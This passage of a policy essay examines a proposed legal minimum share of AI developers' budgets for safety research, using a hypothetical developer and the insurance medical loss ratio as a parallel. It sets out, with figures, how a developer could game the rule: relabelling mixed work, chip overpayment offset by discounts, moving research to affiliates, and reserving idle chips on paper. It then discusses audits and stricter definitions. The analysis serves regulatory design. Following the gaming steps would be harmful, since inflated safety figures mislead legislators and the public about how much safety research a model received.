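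Other developers rent chips from independent suppliers. Some of the largest developers mainly use rented capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Overpaying an independent supplier would normally lose the developer money, but the two companies could agree to offset the overpayment with a discount. The developer might overpay by $500 million for the chips that its safety team uses and get a $500 million discount on the chips for everything else. Its total bill would stay the same while its reported safety spending rose by $500 million.

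A developer could do something similar through a research institute it funds. Suppose the developer gives the institute $1 billion, and the institute spends $200 million on research and keeps the rest or uses it to rent the developer's chips. If the law counted the full grant, the developer would get credit for up to $800 million that paid for no outside research that year. A rule like the AI Futures Project's, which counts computing power given to non-profits, would need a test of which non-profits are independent.

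An AI developer could overpay a company it owns for safety work and count the full payment as safety spending, just as an insurer can overpay its own clinics and count the full payment as medical spending. The evidence on whether insurers overpay their own companies is mixed, and there is no comparable evidence about AI companies. A law should account for the possibility without assuming it would be common.

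### Moving research out of the budget

The developer could also make the rest of its budget look smaller. If it moved $3 billion of capability research to an affiliate outside the law, its budget would fall to $7 billion and its required safety spending to $2.33 billion, $1 billion less than before. If it moved $8.5 billion, its existing $500 million of safety spending would already be a third of what remained.

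A developer might keep some research out of the calculation by training models in a foreign subsidiary, or by moving staff to a product division and calling their work product development. It could also pay another company to do part of the research. The AI Futures Project gives the example of an outside company that uses a developer's own models to produce training data and sends the best of it back. The developer's accounts would record the computing power as serving a customer, even though the developer got a better model from it.

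Insurance offers little evidence about how AI developers might game the denominator of a safety share, because an insurer's denominator is the premiums its customers pay, which are hard to hide or move. The closest parallel is that a corporate group that owns both an insurer and a medical business can move some administrative tasks from the insurer to the medical business.

In their work on rules for AI, Dean and Larsen list the use of outside computing power and the misclassification of research among the problems that worry them most. They think both could happen without deliberate deception, as staff gradually learn which arrangements improve the numbers. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that an auditor has to check both how the developer used the chips it disclosed and whether it used any others.

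### Treating the minimum as a target

A legal minimum can also give companies that exceed it a reason to spend less. If the developer had been spending $4 billion on safety, it could cut that to $3.33 billion and still say it met the national standard.

This is the weakest parallel. Callaghan and colleagues found that insurers with high ratios tended to move down towards the minimum, but chance could explain much of that. Hall and McCue provide better evidence, but only for 2017, when regulators let insurers aim for the minimum after a period of losses.

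A one-third minimum would leave few AI companies with room to cut safety spending. Anthropic estimates that about 6 percent of its research computing goes to safety, far below a third, although the minimum in the example applies to money. Cuts would be a greater risk under a low starting minimum, such as the 5 percent that the AI Futures Project suggests. The hypothetical developer already spends exactly 5 percent of its budget on undisputed safety research, so that rule would require nothing new from it, and a company spending 6 percent could cut back.

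The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models become too dangerous. Some cited what their competitors might do. A legal minimum might limit this kind of weakening, because every company would know that its rivals had to meet it too.

### Combining several methods

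A developer would not need to push any one method very far. The invented developer could close the whole gap this way:

| Step | Gap closed ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Move $1 billion of research to an affiliate | 0.33 |
| Count half of post-training, testing and security as safety | 1.90 |
| Reserve idle chips for safety on paper | 0.49 |
| Overpay for safety's chips, with a discount on others | 0.11 |
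| Total | 2.83 |

The developer would report $3 billion of safety spending on a $9 billion budget and do no more safety research than before. Relabelling other spending as safety would close two thirds of the gap to the required share. It would also leave the fewest documents for an auditor to find, because it needs no contracts with other companies.

### What outsiders can see today

Outsiders could not check any of this from published information, because developers disclose very little about what they spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of them answered. The indicators include testing, whistleblower policies and published safety research, but none measures the share of spending that goes to safety. The institute also found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and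 xAI did not match their companies' behavior, so it considers such commitments an unreliable guide.

Others have tried to estimate the share from staff numbers or publications. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety*, suggested from a rough count that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. A headcount leaves out computing costs and depends on which jobs count as safety work.

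*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort research publications by their titles. A reader pointed out that it had missed safety articles on a separate Anthropic website. Another objected that companies publish little of the research that improves their leading models, so no analysis of publications can show how large the rest of the budget is.

Anthropic's 6 percent is the most direct figure available. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That claim is more persuasive for total computing power than for the share used for safety, because metering how long a chip ran doesn't show what the work was for.

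In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's measurements, Park (2026) writes that an outside check of the 6 percent figure would require Anthropic to publish its definitions alongside the number. Someone else would also have to rerun the sorting software on a random sample of the work, and the check would still cover only one week.

Outside assessors have recently begun to get much more access to AI companies' internal information. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic gave it about 11 weeks of internal data and let it interview employees (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR takes no payment for such work, but the companies give it access and let it use their models for free.

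Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the missing evidence. METR also found that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

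The assessment did not cover safety spending, but it suggests what an audit of a safety share might look like. Auditors could see enough to form a judgement, but the public would have to take much of that judgement on trust. METR had access because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk teams have. A mandate, however, would need auditors whom a developer could not turn away.

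### Rules that would make gaming harder

The insurance record gives the most support to narrow categories with itemised spending, which helped examiners find costs that insurers should not have counted.

For AI, the strictest approach would count only work that does little to improve capabilities. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) look for a definition that would still work if companies reframed their projects to fit it. They would rather classify some harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as safety. Dean and Larsen similarly treat research as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities. Under such a rule, most of the hypothetical developer's $3.8 billion of mixed work would not count, and the developer would have to find real safety research instead.

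A strict definition would also exclude useful work, as the medical loss ratio does with much of the spending on fraud prevention. Developers might prefer safety projects with no commercial use over better ones that also improve the product. One compromise is to cap how much mixed work can count. With a cap of 5 percent of the budget, the developer could claim $500 million of mixed work but would still be $2.33 billion short, however generously it labelled the rest.

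Regulators should also use later data to correct estimates and recover any required spending the company avoided. Insurers update their claims figures, but they can keep part of what they saved by overestimating at first. Suppose a developer counts a $600 million project as safety, and the regulator later learns from its computer records that $400 million of the computing trained a commercial model. The regulator could add $400 million to the next year's requirement. CMS made a similar correction in the risk corridors programme, so this is workable, but it can't resolve disagreements about what counts as safety.

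A market-price test would let a developer that buys from a related company count only the lower of the price it paid and the price an unrelated customer would pay. Experience with insurers shows why such a test might be useful, but not how well it would work, because CMS has not adopted one. Market prices may be easier to establish for computing than for medical care because many unrelated customers rent similar chips, although large customers often negotiate private discounts. The auditor would also have to read all the developer's contracts with a supplier, because the developer could overpay for chips used in safety work in exchange for a discount on other chips. Grants should count only when the recipient spends them on safety research.

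Accounts for the whole corporate group would include research that a developer moves to an affiliate. In the combined example, they would put the missing $1 billion back in the budget. But they should cover only AI research, for the same reason that the NAIC kept insurers' market segments separate. Otherwise, a large technology company might count the wages of guards at all its data centres as AI safety spending. Group accounts would still miss work done by independent contractors, so auditors would have to look for computing power outside the group.

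Published filings make the other rules easier to enforce. Senator Rockefeller's staff relied on insurers' filings, as did Cicala and colleagues. But researchers have had mostly indirect evidence on figures that insurers don't report, such as the prices they pay related clinics.

Dean and Larsen suggest that developers publish a report every two weeks, listing the auditor's unresolved doubts and briefly describing about 30 projects outside capability research. A random draw would select the projects, with larger ones more likely to appear. If 5 percent of the computing power in that category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 79 percent of the time, and almost always if 20 percent were mislabelled. Readers would still have to recognise the problem from a short description that the company had written.

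They also want the reports to carry legal liability, for example by being included in a company's financial disclosures. Executives who could face penalties for a false figure would have a reason to check it themselves.

If developers had to publish everything about their safety research, they might avoid using their newest code in it, which could make the results less relevant to their newest models. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions to the publication requirement. METR's experience suggests that developers would ask for many exceptions.

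### Would a leaky minimum still help?

A mandate might still increase real safety spending even if developers game it. Insurers gamed the medical loss ratio rule too, but those with low ratios still raised them by far more than relabelling can explain. If the hypothetical developer closed two thirds of its gap to the required share with accounting and one third with real research, its real safety spending would rise from $500 million to about $1.4 billion. A supporter of the mandate could fairly call that a success, even though most of the reported increase would be false.

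The comparison is probably too generous. Insurers with low ratios were on average 8 percentage points below their minimum, while the developer is 28 points below its own. Claims were also a large category and fairly hard to fake, so insurers had to make much of the adjustment by actually paying more in claims or lowering premiums.

A developer would use the cheapest methods first. Relabelling costs almost nothing, so the developer would relabel as much as it could before raising real spending. Under a loose definition, its $3.8 billion of mixed work would cover the whole gap, and the law might add nothing to safety research. If the law had a 5 percent cap on mixed work and auditors could block the other methods, it would add about $2.3 billion.

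A rule with loopholes could also do some harm. The developer would report spending a third of its budget on safety when only 5 percent was indisputably for safety, and legislators who believed the report might see less need for other safeguards. An insurer's inflated ratio costs customers part of a rebate, but an inflated safety share could lead people to believe that a dangerous model had received far more safety research than it had.
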